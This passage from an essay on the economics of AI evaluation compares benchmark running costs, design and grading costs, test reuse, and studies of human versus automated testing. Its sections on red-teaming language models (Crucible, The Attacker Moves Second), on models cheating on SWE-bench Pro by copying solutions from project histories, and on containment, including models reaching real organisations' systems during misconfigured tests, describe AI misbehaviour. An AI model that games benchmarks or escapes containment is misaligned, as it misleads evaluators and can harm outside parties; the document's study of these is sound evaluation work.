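Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares the running costs of well-known benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models. That is $1.84 per attempt on average, but the range is enormous. Dividing the price of a complete run by the number of tasks gives these figures:

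| Benchmark | One task | Cost of one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench | A scientific problem | $0.002–$0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | An errand on a website | $0.02–$5.40 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing a paper's results | $0.04–$11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing a reported fault in a program | $0.08–$32 |
| MLE-Bench | Entering a machine-learning competition | about $73 |
| PaperBench | Replicating a machine-learning paper from scratch | about $475 |

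The last two figures are for older OpenAI models, so a current model may cost more or less. Much of the spread comes from model prices, but the software around the model also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A team may therefore save more by changing its model or software than by changing its mix of tests.

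Costs also varied widely in *AIRTBench*'s security challenges. Across all 12 models, the average cost of an attempt ranged from just under $0.10 to $86.40, a much wider range than the $0.13 to $6.70 given earlier for two of them. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive, and its failed attempts averaged $133.35.

Failed attempts cost more than successful ones because an attempt ends as soon as the model breaks in, but otherwise continues for up to 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 46.9%. Its successful attempts cost $0.77 on average and its failed ones $11.92, so each success cost $14.29 once failures are included. At the same two averages, a success rate of 5%, about nine times lower, would have raised the cost per success 16-fold, to $227. This kind of test therefore gets more expensive as the target gets safer. A lower step limit would save money, but it would also stop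 some attempts that would have succeeded later.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

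The $300 limit was not enforced correctly for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices yet, so the software calculated spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 actually cost $545–572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterwards, but a team with a fixed budget would have had to find the extra money.

Running only part of a benchmark can also reduce testing costs. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for one large collection of language tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. These reductions apply to ranking models, not to finding failures, because a task that adds nothing to the ranking may be the only one that exposes a particular type of failure.

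### Design and human baselines

Hugging Face's prices don't include the labour of writing the tasks. At $150 an hour, the rate used for the pharmacy's expert, a task that takes 13 hours to write and try out costs about $2,000.

Tasks taken from existing material also need expert time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company built that benchmark from 1,699 programming tasks based on real faults in public software projects. Three experts independently reviewed each task, and OpenAI kept 500, which works out to about ten reviews per task kept. If a review takes half an hour and an expert costs $150 an hour, the reviews alone cost about $765 for each task in the finished benchmark.

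FrontierMath Erdős was probably much cheaper to design. Bloom picked its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on a website he already ran. Volunteers and researchers had translated 50 of the 68 into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

Some evaluations also need a human baseline, a measurement of how well people do on the same tasks. To get one for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant $150 for four and a half hours of work, and $10,000 in total prizes. With 40 participants, that would come to $16,000, or about $89 per person per hour.

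Long tasks make baselines much more expensive. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each, and its baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts. If every expert had used the full eight hours at $150 an hour, the baseline would have cost about $85,000. The computing time for one agent to attempt all seven tasks costs between $140 and $840, by Hugging Face's figures. Later evaluations can reuse the baseline as long as the tasks don't change, so it counts as a design cost. A team that only wants a list of failures doesn't need a baseline.

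### Grading and checking

PaperBench grades each replication against about 416 criteria. Grading with o3-mini, a small model, costs $66 per paper. Grading with the larger o1 would cost about $830, about twice the $400 in model fees for the agent's attempt. The choice of grader can therefore determine whether most of the budget goes to running tests or to grading them.

Human review costs even more. Adamczewski and Bloom compare their benchmark with First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees reviewed 39 proofs written by AI systems. Each proof had two or three referees, which makes between 78 and 117 reports. At a hypothetical four hours each, the reports would cost $47,000–$70,000, and the organisers would need new ones for every new system.

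A program checks the proofs in FrontierMath Erdős, so grading costs almost nothing. But the model has to write its proof in Lean, which shifts some of the cost from grading to running the test and means that a model can find a correct argument and still fail. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model settled one Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

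Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found errors in the test environment in roughly 40% of runs on two of its benchmarks. Passes can also be wrong. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. If a person needs ten minutes to read the record of a run, checking it costs $25, which is more than the run itself costs on most of the benchmarks in the table.

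### How reuse changes the cost ratio

A team pays to design a test once, but pays to run and grade it at every use. If the design costs D and each use costs r, the average cost per use after m uses is D/m + r.

Suppose a designed task costs $2,000 to write and $5 to run and grade. A generator writes a task for $0.02, which also costs $5 to run and grade. If the team uses the generated task once, it costs $5.02, and reusing it saves at most two cents. For the designed task, reuse makes a large difference:

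| Uses of the designed task | Cost per use | Cost ratio, c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2,005 | about 400 |
| 10 | $205 | 41 |
| 100 | $25 | 5 |
| 400 | $10 | 2 |
| 2,000 | $6 | 1.2 |

Comparing design costs alone would give a ratio of 100,000. The running cost brings it down to 400, and reuse does the rest.

A developer that tests every version of a model could realistically use the same test hundreds of times. The research group EleutherAI, for example, released 154 intermediate versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 versions in all.

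Böhme and Paul's model gives opposite results for ratios of 400 and 2. For 90% coverage, a ratio of 400 is far above their limit for groups of any size, so random testing is better. A ratio of 2 is below the break-even point for equal groups, so systematic testing is better in that case.

The lower ratio applies only if each use of a task can reveal something new. Rerunning a task on an unchanged chatbot that always gives the same answer reveals nothing, but running it on a new version can show that an old failure has come back or that a change has introduced a new one. The pharmacy team, with one chatbot to release, should therefore use a ratio close to 400, while a developer with 400 versions to test can use one close to 2. Even the developer should expect a task to reveal fewer new types of failure over time, because engineers will have fixed the failures it exposed in earlier versions.

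### Rerunning a test that sometimes passes

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The earlier formula for the number of random tests also gives the number of attempts needed to see such a failure. If a failure occurs in 20% of attempts, the team needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, since ln(0.1)/ln(0.8) = 10.3.

Rerunning a task adds no design cost. Eleven attempts at the $2,000 task cost $2,055, only 2.5% more than a single attempt. Eleven attempts at one generated task cost $55.02, so the cost ratio between the two tasks falls from 400 for single attempts to 37. But with a generator, the team could run 11 different tasks for $55.22, only 20 cents more. That will usually be the better choice, unless the team wants to know how often one particular failure occurs.

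Reruns are much harder to afford when each attempt is expensive. Eleven attempts at all 68 Erdős conjectures could cost up to $224,400. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought their total spending to more than $220,000. Astra solved three more conjectures, two of them in only one of three attempts. A single attempt at either of those two would probably have failed. They also tried 56 other conjectures at least twice each, for a total of 172 attempts, and Astra solved none of them. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability has the same problem, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't do something.

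Hugging Face suggests eight runs per task for a credible comparison of agents, which would raise the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. It cites a τ-bench result in which an agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when a task counted only if the agent passed it all eight times. If the agent's chance of passing had been 60% on every task, the second score would have been 0.6^8, or 1.7%. So the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

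This suggests that it would be cheaper to run every task two or three times and spend the remaining reruns on tasks with mixed results. This plan works for estimating an agent's reliability, but it can miss rare failures. If an agent fails a task in 1% of attempts, three attempts will miss the failure 97% of the time, and a 90% chance of seeing it takes 230 attempts. If the failure would do serious harm, the team has to keep rerunning the task even if it has always passed.

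### What shortens a test's life

A designed task becomes cheap per use only if it stays useful long enough. If the $2,000 task becomes useless after 40 uses instead of 400, each use costs $55 instead of $10, and the ratio rises from 2 to 11.

#### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer show which of them is better or expose many failures. This can happen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

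FrontierMath Erdős is also becoming less useful as a test, although models have solved few of its problems in the official runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

#### Leakage

Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI plans to leave out problems that were solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. When it updated its list in October, none of the models it had evaluated were trained on data from after June 2026, so all 68 problems were still usable for those models. If a model were trained on all 17 solutions, 51 problems would be left.

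OpenAI looked for leakage in SWE-bench Verified by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash could output the wording of the problem and the lines of code that fixed it.

When a test's solutions have leaked into a model's training data, the model's failures are still informative, but its passes aren't. OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unusual text that helps developers keep a document out of their training data. It also favours tasks that experts write privately, though it acknowledges that these tasks take a lot of resources.

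An organisation that keeps a test private can't share its cost with others. Hugging Face would like evaluators to publish complete records of their runs, so that others don't pay for the same evaluation again. Such records would reveal a private benchmark's questions, so publishing them makes most sense for tests that are already public or close to saturation.

#### Errors in the test

Expert-written tests can contain far more errors than their owners have noticed or expect. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed errors in 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition, which *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates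 to 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set.

OpenAI audited the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the task description. If nobody could fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Part of any further gain might then come from memorized answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

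OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. A separate review by five engineers per task counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

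The best score, 80.3%, is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that OpenAI considers sound, so models must be passing some broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

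Repairing a test takes a lot of labour, but it can be a good investment if the test will be used many times. The $2,000 task costs $4,000 in total over 400 uses. If 30% of such tasks are broken and their results are worthless, the team wastes an average of $1,200 per task. Having five engineers each review a task for half an hour costs $375, which pays for itself if at least a third of the broken tasks are repaired before their first use as a result. The same review would not be worthwhile for a generated task that costs $5.02 and runs once, so for those tasks the team has to rely on automatic filters and check a sample by hand.

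### The cost of containment

Adamczewski and Bloom ran their agent and the proof checker in separate isolated environments, neither with network access, so that the agent couldn't tamper with the checker. To replace what the agent would otherwise have found online, they gave it an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Most of this is a one-time set-up cost, but monitoring and resetting the environment adds to the cost of every run.

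Containment can also fail. In 2026, Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities after some of its models reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. Such a halt delays every evaluation that uses the same environment, and the developer also has to investigate the incident and deal with the organisations affected.

The cost of each run should include the risk of an incident. Suppose one run in 100,000 leads to an incident that costs $1 million. That adds an expected $10 to every run, which raises the cost of a generated task from $5.02 to $15.02 and the cost of a designed task, used once, from $2,005 to $2,015. The cost ratio falls from 400 to 134. At the original price, $1 million spent on generated tasks would buy about 200,000 runs and lead to two incidents on average, which is a reason to run fewer tests and choose them more carefully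 when agents can do real damage.

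## What people and machines find in direct comparisons

To use a cost ratio, a team also needs to know what each kind of test finds. Several research groups have had people and programs test the same system and compared the results. The outcome depends a good deal on who grades the tests, how many people take part and what the researchers count.

### A random tester, 13 students and a library's users

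Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues, in *Finding Faults* (2008), compared random testing, manual testing and users' bug reports. They tested software written in Eiffel, a language that lets programmers attach contracts stating what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. A broken contract signals a failure, so no person has to grade the test. Their tool, AutoTest, ran the code on random inputs mixed with extreme values, such as the largest number the computer can store.

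For the comparison with manual testing, 13 computer science students spent two hours looking for faults in three classes (self-contained units of code). The researchers had written two of the classes, with deliberate faults, and had adapted the third from EiffelBase, a widely used library. AutoTest spent 90 minutes on each class, in 30 short sessions with different random inputs.

Together, the students found 14 faults. AutoTest found nine of those, plus two that the students missed. More than 60% of the students found three of the five faults that AutoTest missed. One of the three was an infinite loop, which AutoTest can't report because it treats a test that runs out of time as inconclusive. The other two were missing conditions of a kind that AutoTest is usually good at finding, so it probably missed them by chance.

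Individually, the students found an average of 4.3 faults, and six of the 14 faults were each found by only one student. A team that hired one student for two hours could expect to find about four faults, while AutoTest found 11 in four and a half hours of computer time. Hiring all 13 students at the pharmacy expert's rate of $150 an hour would cost $3,900, or about $280 per fault, while the computer time would cost a few dollars at most. But AutoTest was cheap partly because someone had already written the contracts, which take up 17,783 of EiffelBase's 58,321 lines. The students used the contracts for grading too, so the experiment doesn't show how either side would do without them.

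The overlap with users' reports was much smaller. The researchers ran AutoTest for half an hour on each of the library classes in which users had reported faults. It found 268 faults, including only four of the 25 that users had reported. Three classes that handle files and folders accounted for 183 of the 268, and the researchers weren't sure that all 183 were faults in the software.

The faults also differed in kind. In a larger run on 39 EiffelBase classes, AutoTest found 165 faults, and 62% of them were mistakes in contracts, compared with 36% of the 28 faults that users reported. About 30% of AutoTest's faults involved missing objects or extreme numbers in contracts. Users reported none of these, perhaps because they never encountered them or didn't think them worth reporting. Users did report four infinite loops, and they gave all but one of their 28 reports medium or high priority.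 AutoTest's faults are real mistakes, but the number of them is a poor measure of how much trouble they cause.

The number of distinct failure types may also be lower than 165. In 54 cases, the code failed because it relied on other code that was faulty, so one repair could fix several of these.

Ciupa and colleagues recommend running AutoTest before people start testing, because it finds most of the faults they would find at almost no extra cost. They also recommend combining several runs, since the number of faults is predictable from run to run but the kinds of fault are not. *On the number and nature of faults found by random testing*, a study by some of the same researchers, reports that 1,215 hours of random testing on 27 classes produced more than 6 million failures. No one testing by hand could produce that many, so a comparison between people and machines has to count the faults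 that cause the failures.

### When people have to check the generated tests

Most software has no contracts, so a person has to decide whether each result is right. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two controlled experiments on this situation, with 97 people in total. Some wrote tests for a Java class by hand. Others started from tests generated by EvoSuite, a tool designed to execute as much of the code as possible. Everyone had one hour per class, and each class contained five planted faults.

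EvoSuite runs the code and records the result as the expected answer, because it has no information about what the code is supposed to do. If the code is wrong, the expected answer is wrong too, until a person notices and changes it. The experiments therefore automated the design of the tests but left people to check the expected answers.

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 49 people, mostly students, to one of three classes and one of the two methods. The averages were:

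| Class | Code executed: EvoSuite / by hand | Planted faults found: EvoSuite / by hand | Tests with a wrong expected answer: EvoSuite / by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option | 91% / 38% | 0.4 / 0.9 | 8.5 / 1.2 |
| Rational | 98% / 91% | 2.3 / 2.6 | 5.1 / 2.8 |
| DocType | 33% / 36% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.5 / 0.8 |

On the class Option, people using EvoSuite executed more than twice as much of the code but found no more faults, and they left about seven times as many wrong answers in their tests. The number of faults found did not differ reliably on any class. With only six to nine people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

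In the second experiment, 48 students each tested one class with EvoSuite and another by hand, in varying order. Across both experiments, EvoSuite increased some measures of code coverage by up to 300%, but Fraser and colleagues measured no improvement in the number of faults people found. People using the tool seemed to spend most of their time working out what it had produced.

Everyone in the first experiment had one hour, so the number of tests each group finished also gives a rough cost ratio. On Option, people using EvoSuite finished with 47 tests on average, compared with 15 for people working by hand, so a handwritten test took about three times as much of a person's time. On the other two classes, both groups finished with nearly the same number of tests, so the ratio was about 1. The tool needed only a minute to generate its tests, but people still had to understand and correct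 them, so its speed saved little money.

This may explain why generated tests did so much better in the Eiffel study. AutoTest checked results automatically and could run as many tests as time allowed, while EvoSuite's users had to check results themselves and each had only an hour.

*Random Testing versus Partition Testing* (2011), a Norwegian master's thesis, made a smaller comparison between tests from Randoop, a random test generator, and handmade partition tests on Buddi, an open-source program. Partition testing covered more of the code, a difference that was statistically significant at the 10% level, but the fault rates didn't differ significantly. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the generated tests had higher coverage, but again there was no detectable difference in faults. Coverage is therefore not a reliable guide to which kind of test finds more faults.

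### Automated and manual attacks on language models

The largest comparison for AI systems comes from Crucible, a website where anyone can try to break a language model's defences. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Each challenge has one goal, usually to obtain text that the model is supposed to protect. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the AI security company that runs Crucible, so they may have a commercial interest in how automated red-teaming performs.

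Each case is one user's work on one challenge, however many attempts it took. Users who automated at least part of their work solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Users automated any of their work in only 347 of about 6,600 cases. They succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they used automation alone, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they combined it with manual work.

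Users chose their own method, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the users. Those who wrote scripts to attack a model were probably more knowledgeable about the subject and more determined than the average user. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes.

The choice of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. Based on their success rates on each challenge, manual users would still have solved about 48% if they had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as automated users.

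The way the researchers identified automation is a bigger concern. They had to infer it from the records, first labelling sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A visitor who makes five half-hearted attempts and leaves therefore counts as a manual failure. There were probably many such visitors, since half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer and 41% never solved anything. A fairer test would compare automated users with manual users who made a similar effort.

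"Automated" also has a broader meaning on Crucible than in a comparison of generated and designed tests. It covers scripts that send human-written prompts as well as scripts that write their own. The 69.5% is therefore the success rate of people using scripts, and a generator working alone might do better or worse.

Automated users made many more attempts per session than manual users, but it's unclear how many more. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. At that average, the 868 automated sessions they report would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, automated sessions can have averaged only about 72 attempts, still nine times the manual average. Just under 2% of all attempts succeeded, so the price per attempt would matter a great deal to a team paying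 for them.

#### Where manual work did better

Manual users had a higher success rate than automated users on five of the 30 challenges. This is weak evidence, because only about two to 17 people used automation on each of the five. On "librarian", manual users succeeded 41% of the time and automated users 25%, but only about four people used automation and one of them succeeded.

Manual users were also faster when they succeeded, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated users. These times should be treated with caution because the reported results are inconsistent. Mulla and colleagues call the difference 5.2-fold, but the medians give a ratio of 7.7. They also report a manual solving time for one challenge that no manual user solved, according to their own results table.

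Even accurate times wouldn't show how much labour each method took. They count from a user's first attempt and include meals, sleep and weeks away from the site. The comparison also includes only successes, and easy challenges that people solve quickly by hand lower the manual median. A team paying by the hour would need to know the working time for every case, including the failures.

The results are most relevant to a team that already suspects a particular weakness and wants to know whether someone can exploit it. They are much less useful for learning how to find new types of failure, because all users attempting a given challenge had the same goal.

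### Hundreds of people against one search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automated attacks on defended language models in 29 scenarios. The human competition participants together succeeded in all 29, the best individual succeeded in 75%, and an automated search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries.

Nasr and colleagues give several reasons to be careful about calling this a clear win for people. The group was credited with a scenario if any one participant succeeded, and sometimes hundreds tried. If each of 300 people had only a 1% chance, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. The search was run only once per scenario. Its results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers expect that several runs would have raised its score considerably. The Eiffel study had a milder version of the pooling problem, because it counted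 13 students as one tester.

Comparing the search with individuals removes that problem, but only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The search did better than two of them, and the third beat it by about two scenarios.

People in an open competition also differ widely in skill. Some are experts, many are beginners, and a few may submit the same thing repeatedly. Their average result would understate what a good tester can do, while the best participant may be better than anyone a company could hire. Participants also worked harder on some scenarios than on others, but the search had the same limit of 800 queries on each. Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on every scenario.

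An attempt by a person is not equivalent to an attempt by a program. A person may think for ten minutes before submitting one prompt, while a program can submit many in that time. Comparing results per attempt therefore makes people look efficient, while comparing them per hour may favour the program. A team with a budget can avoid choosing between these measures by comparing results for the money spent.

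That is hard to do for a competition. The prizes for the top seven participants came to $14,600, with another $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. But more than 500 people took part, and most of them won little or nothing. At $150 an hour, one hour from each of 500 people would be worth $75,000. A company that can attract enough volunteers might get similar work for the cost of the prizes, but if it has to hire testers, it should use the cost of their time.

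### How a price per finding can mislead

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, the network-testing study from October 2026, does put a price on each finding. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model tested a practice network with known weaknesses, each using the same supporting software, or harness:

| Model | Model fees | Confirmed findings | Fees per finding |
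| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | $72.30 | 27 | $2.68 |
| Opus 4.7 | $89.70 | 29 | $3.09 |
| Opus 4.8 | $112.40 | 31 | $3.63 |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest cost per finding but found the fewest weaknesses. Opus 4.8 found four more for an extra $40.10, or about $10 each. Two of the four had severity scores of 8.5 and 9.0 out of 10, so most organisations would pay the difference. Comparing testers by cost per finding favours those that stop after the easy findings.

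Nine of the 31 findings are repeats of the same technique on other targets, which leaves 22 distinct weaknesses at about $5.11 each. The repeats may still be useful to a network owner, because each machine needs its own repair, but they would not add to a count of failure types.

These prices cover model fees only. Opus 4.8's report contained one false finding as well as the 31 real ones, and a client would want someone to check all 32. The cost of that depends on how long each check takes:

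| Time to check one finding, at $150 an hour | Cost of checking | Total cost per confirmed finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | $0 | $3.63 |
| 2 minutes | $160 | about $9 |
| 15 minutes | $1,200 | about $42 |

The study compares its harness with a hypothetical junior penetration tester who needs 8–16 hours for equivalent coverage. At $150 an hour, the tester would cost $1,200–$2,400, or 10–21 times the model fees. No tester was hired, so the hours, the rate and the tester's ability to find the same weaknesses are all assumptions. A tester who found all 31 weaknesses would cost $39–$77 per finding. If each of the harness's findings takes 15 minutes to check, the harness costs $42 per finding, which is within that range and removes most of its advantage.

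The practice network also favours the harness because its designers planted well-known kinds of weakness that the harness has instructions for finding. According to the study, this inflates the results compared with a real network, and human testers also provide judgement and advice on repairs. A team can still use the model fees to budget for a similar test, but the fees don't show how much cheaper the harness is than a person.

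### What a fair comparison has to record

A team can run a small comparison of its own before committing the whole budget. Suppose the pharmacy team spends about half of its $10,000 on each kind of test, with these invented results:

| | Automated tests | Designed tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 20,000 | 33 |
| Full cost | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Confirmed failures | 700 | 15 |
| Failure types | 24 | 12 |
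| Types the other method missed | 19 | 7 |
| Serious types | 2 | 4 |
| Cost per failure | $7 | $330 |
| Cost per type | $208 | $413 |
| Cost per serious type | $2,500 | $1,238 |

Either method can look cheaper, depending on which figure is reported. Automated tests cost one forty-sixth as much as the expert per failure found and half as much per type of failure, but the expert costs half as much per serious type.

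**Full cost** covers everything from design to containment, including the hours of volunteers and salaried staff, with one-time set-up costs listed separately. The team should also record how much it had spent when each type first turned up. Suppose the first 2,000 automated tests cost $500 and exposed 20 of the 24 types, while the other 18,000 cost $4,500 and exposed only four more, or $1,125 per type. The overall average of $208 per type would hide the fact that the expert had become the better buy.

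**Distinct failure types** have to be counted the same way for both methods. Ideally, one person groups all the failures without knowing which method found them, and a second person repeats part of the work. Ciupa and colleagues had one person classify every fault to keep the classification consistent, but they acknowledged that someone else might have classified the faults differently. If the person grouping the pharmacy's failures splits the generator's results more finely than the expert's, the count will overstate how many types the generator found.

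**The overlap** shows what the team would lose by dropping one method. In the example, the two methods found 31 types between them, including five that both found. Without the expert, the team would have missed the expert's other seven, including at least two of the serious ones. If the overlap were 11 of the expert's 12 types, the expert would have added only one, and the case for hiring that person again would be weak.

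The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many types both methods missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The automated tests found 5 of the expert's 12 types. If the 24 types they found in all are the same share of the total, there are 24 × 12/5, or about 58 types, and both methods missed 27 of them. This assumes that whether one method finds a type doesn't affect the chance that the other does. The true total is probably higher if some types are easy for both methods to find, and lower if each method specialises in different types. For the Eiffel classes with users' reports, the same formula gives 25 × 268/4, or 1,675 faults, which is probably too high because AutoTest and the users were finding different kinds of fault.

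**Severity** should be rated for each type, again by someone who doesn't know which method found it. The team should finish the ratings before calculating the totals, or it may be tempted to choose weights that favour the method it already prefers.

If the team has several testers, it should assign them to methods at random, as Fraser and colleagues did, and report individual results as well as the group's total. It should also run the generator several times independently. It should test the same version of the chatbot with both the testers and the generator, and apply the same rule for what counts as a failure.

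Even a well-run comparison of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty. The expert leads four to two in serious types, but a different expert or another run of the generator could reverse that. The larger gap in cost per failure is much more certain, but it is the least useful figure for a team that wants a list of things to fix. The team could therefore treat the first $10,000 as a trial, keep both methods for the next round, and shift money gradually as the records accumulate.

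## Getting more from generated tests

In the pharmacy team's invented trial, the first 2,000 automated tests exposed 20 types of failure and the other 18,000 exposed only four more. Many of the later tests probably resembled earlier ones. The team has cheaper options than paying for more designed tests. It can pick generated tests that differ from those it has already run, or have the expert write a few starting points and let a model turn each into many tests.

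### Choosing tests that differ from earlier ones

Adaptive random testing picks varied inputs from a random generator. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the basic version:

1. Run one random test and record it.
2. Draw several candidates at random (usually ten).
3. For each candidate, find the recorded test most like it and measure the distance between the two.
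4. Run the candidate with the largest distance, record it and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails or the budget runs out.

Suppose the chatbot has correctly answered questions about children who weigh 20 and 90 pounds, and the generator offers candidate questions with weights of 22, 55 and 88 pounds. The 22 and 88 are each 2 pounds from a tested weight. The 55 is 35 pounds from the nearest one, so the team runs that question.

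The method relies on failing inputs lying close together, as they would if the chatbot got every dose wrong for weights between 40 and 60 pounds. Several studies of real and experimental programs have found continuous regions of failing inputs. In an early experiment on 12 numerical programs with planted errors, adaptive random testing needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to expose the first failure. If the failing inputs are isolated points, spreading the tests out helps little or not at all.

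The drawback is that the number of distance calculations grows roughly with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates per test, a run of 100 tests takes about 50,000 calculations, and a run of 10,000 takes about 500 million.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that this overhead makes the method useless in most situations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with small deliberate errors, and criticized earlier studies for using unreasonably high failure rates. Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (2025), describe one of these errors, which affected about 1 input in 66,000 in a program that classifies triangles. Random testing exposed it in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, although the number of tests didn't differ significantly.

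Even if choosing varied tests had halved the number of tests, to about 33,000, avoiding the other 33,000 would have taken 5.5 billion distance calculations. The method would have saved time only if running a test took more than 165,000 times as long as calculating a distance.

In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011), who had worked on the Eiffel study described earlier, objected to the planted faults because he distrusts any conclusion about testing that comes from them. His objection matters for how many tests each method needs, but the distance calculations take just as long whether the faults are real or planted.

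#### Reducing the comparisons

Later researchers have tried to keep the variety and cut the overhead. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, sort past tests into groups so that similar tests usually fall in the same group, and compare each candidate only with tests in its own group. This exposed the first failure sooner than the original method on all 23 programs they tried, but was still slower than plain random testing on 22 of them.

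Those programs were small and fast, which favours random testing. Huang and colleagues also used a record of real faults in Drupal, a website management system whose 47 modules can be switched on or off. Random testing needed 173 tests on average to expose all 160 faults, and the better version of their method needed 54. Choosing those tests took an extra 0.7 seconds, or about 6 milliseconds for each test avoided, so the method saves time if tests take longer than that to run.

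Biagiola and colleagues go further by replacing comparisons between individual tests with a running count. Their tests of web applications are sequences of actions, such as opening a page and then adding a customer. The program counts how often each pair of consecutive actions (a q-gram of length two) has occurred and chooses the candidate test that makes the counts most even. By their calculation, the method is worthwhile once a test takes about ten times as long as one diversity calculation, down from 165,000 times.

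The experiment covered six web applications, with eight hours per run. Each test took about four seconds to run. The original method spent another 17 seconds choosing each test, so it finished 1,162 tests on average, while random testing finished 3,877. The q-gram method took about half a second to choose each test and ran as many tests as random testing did.

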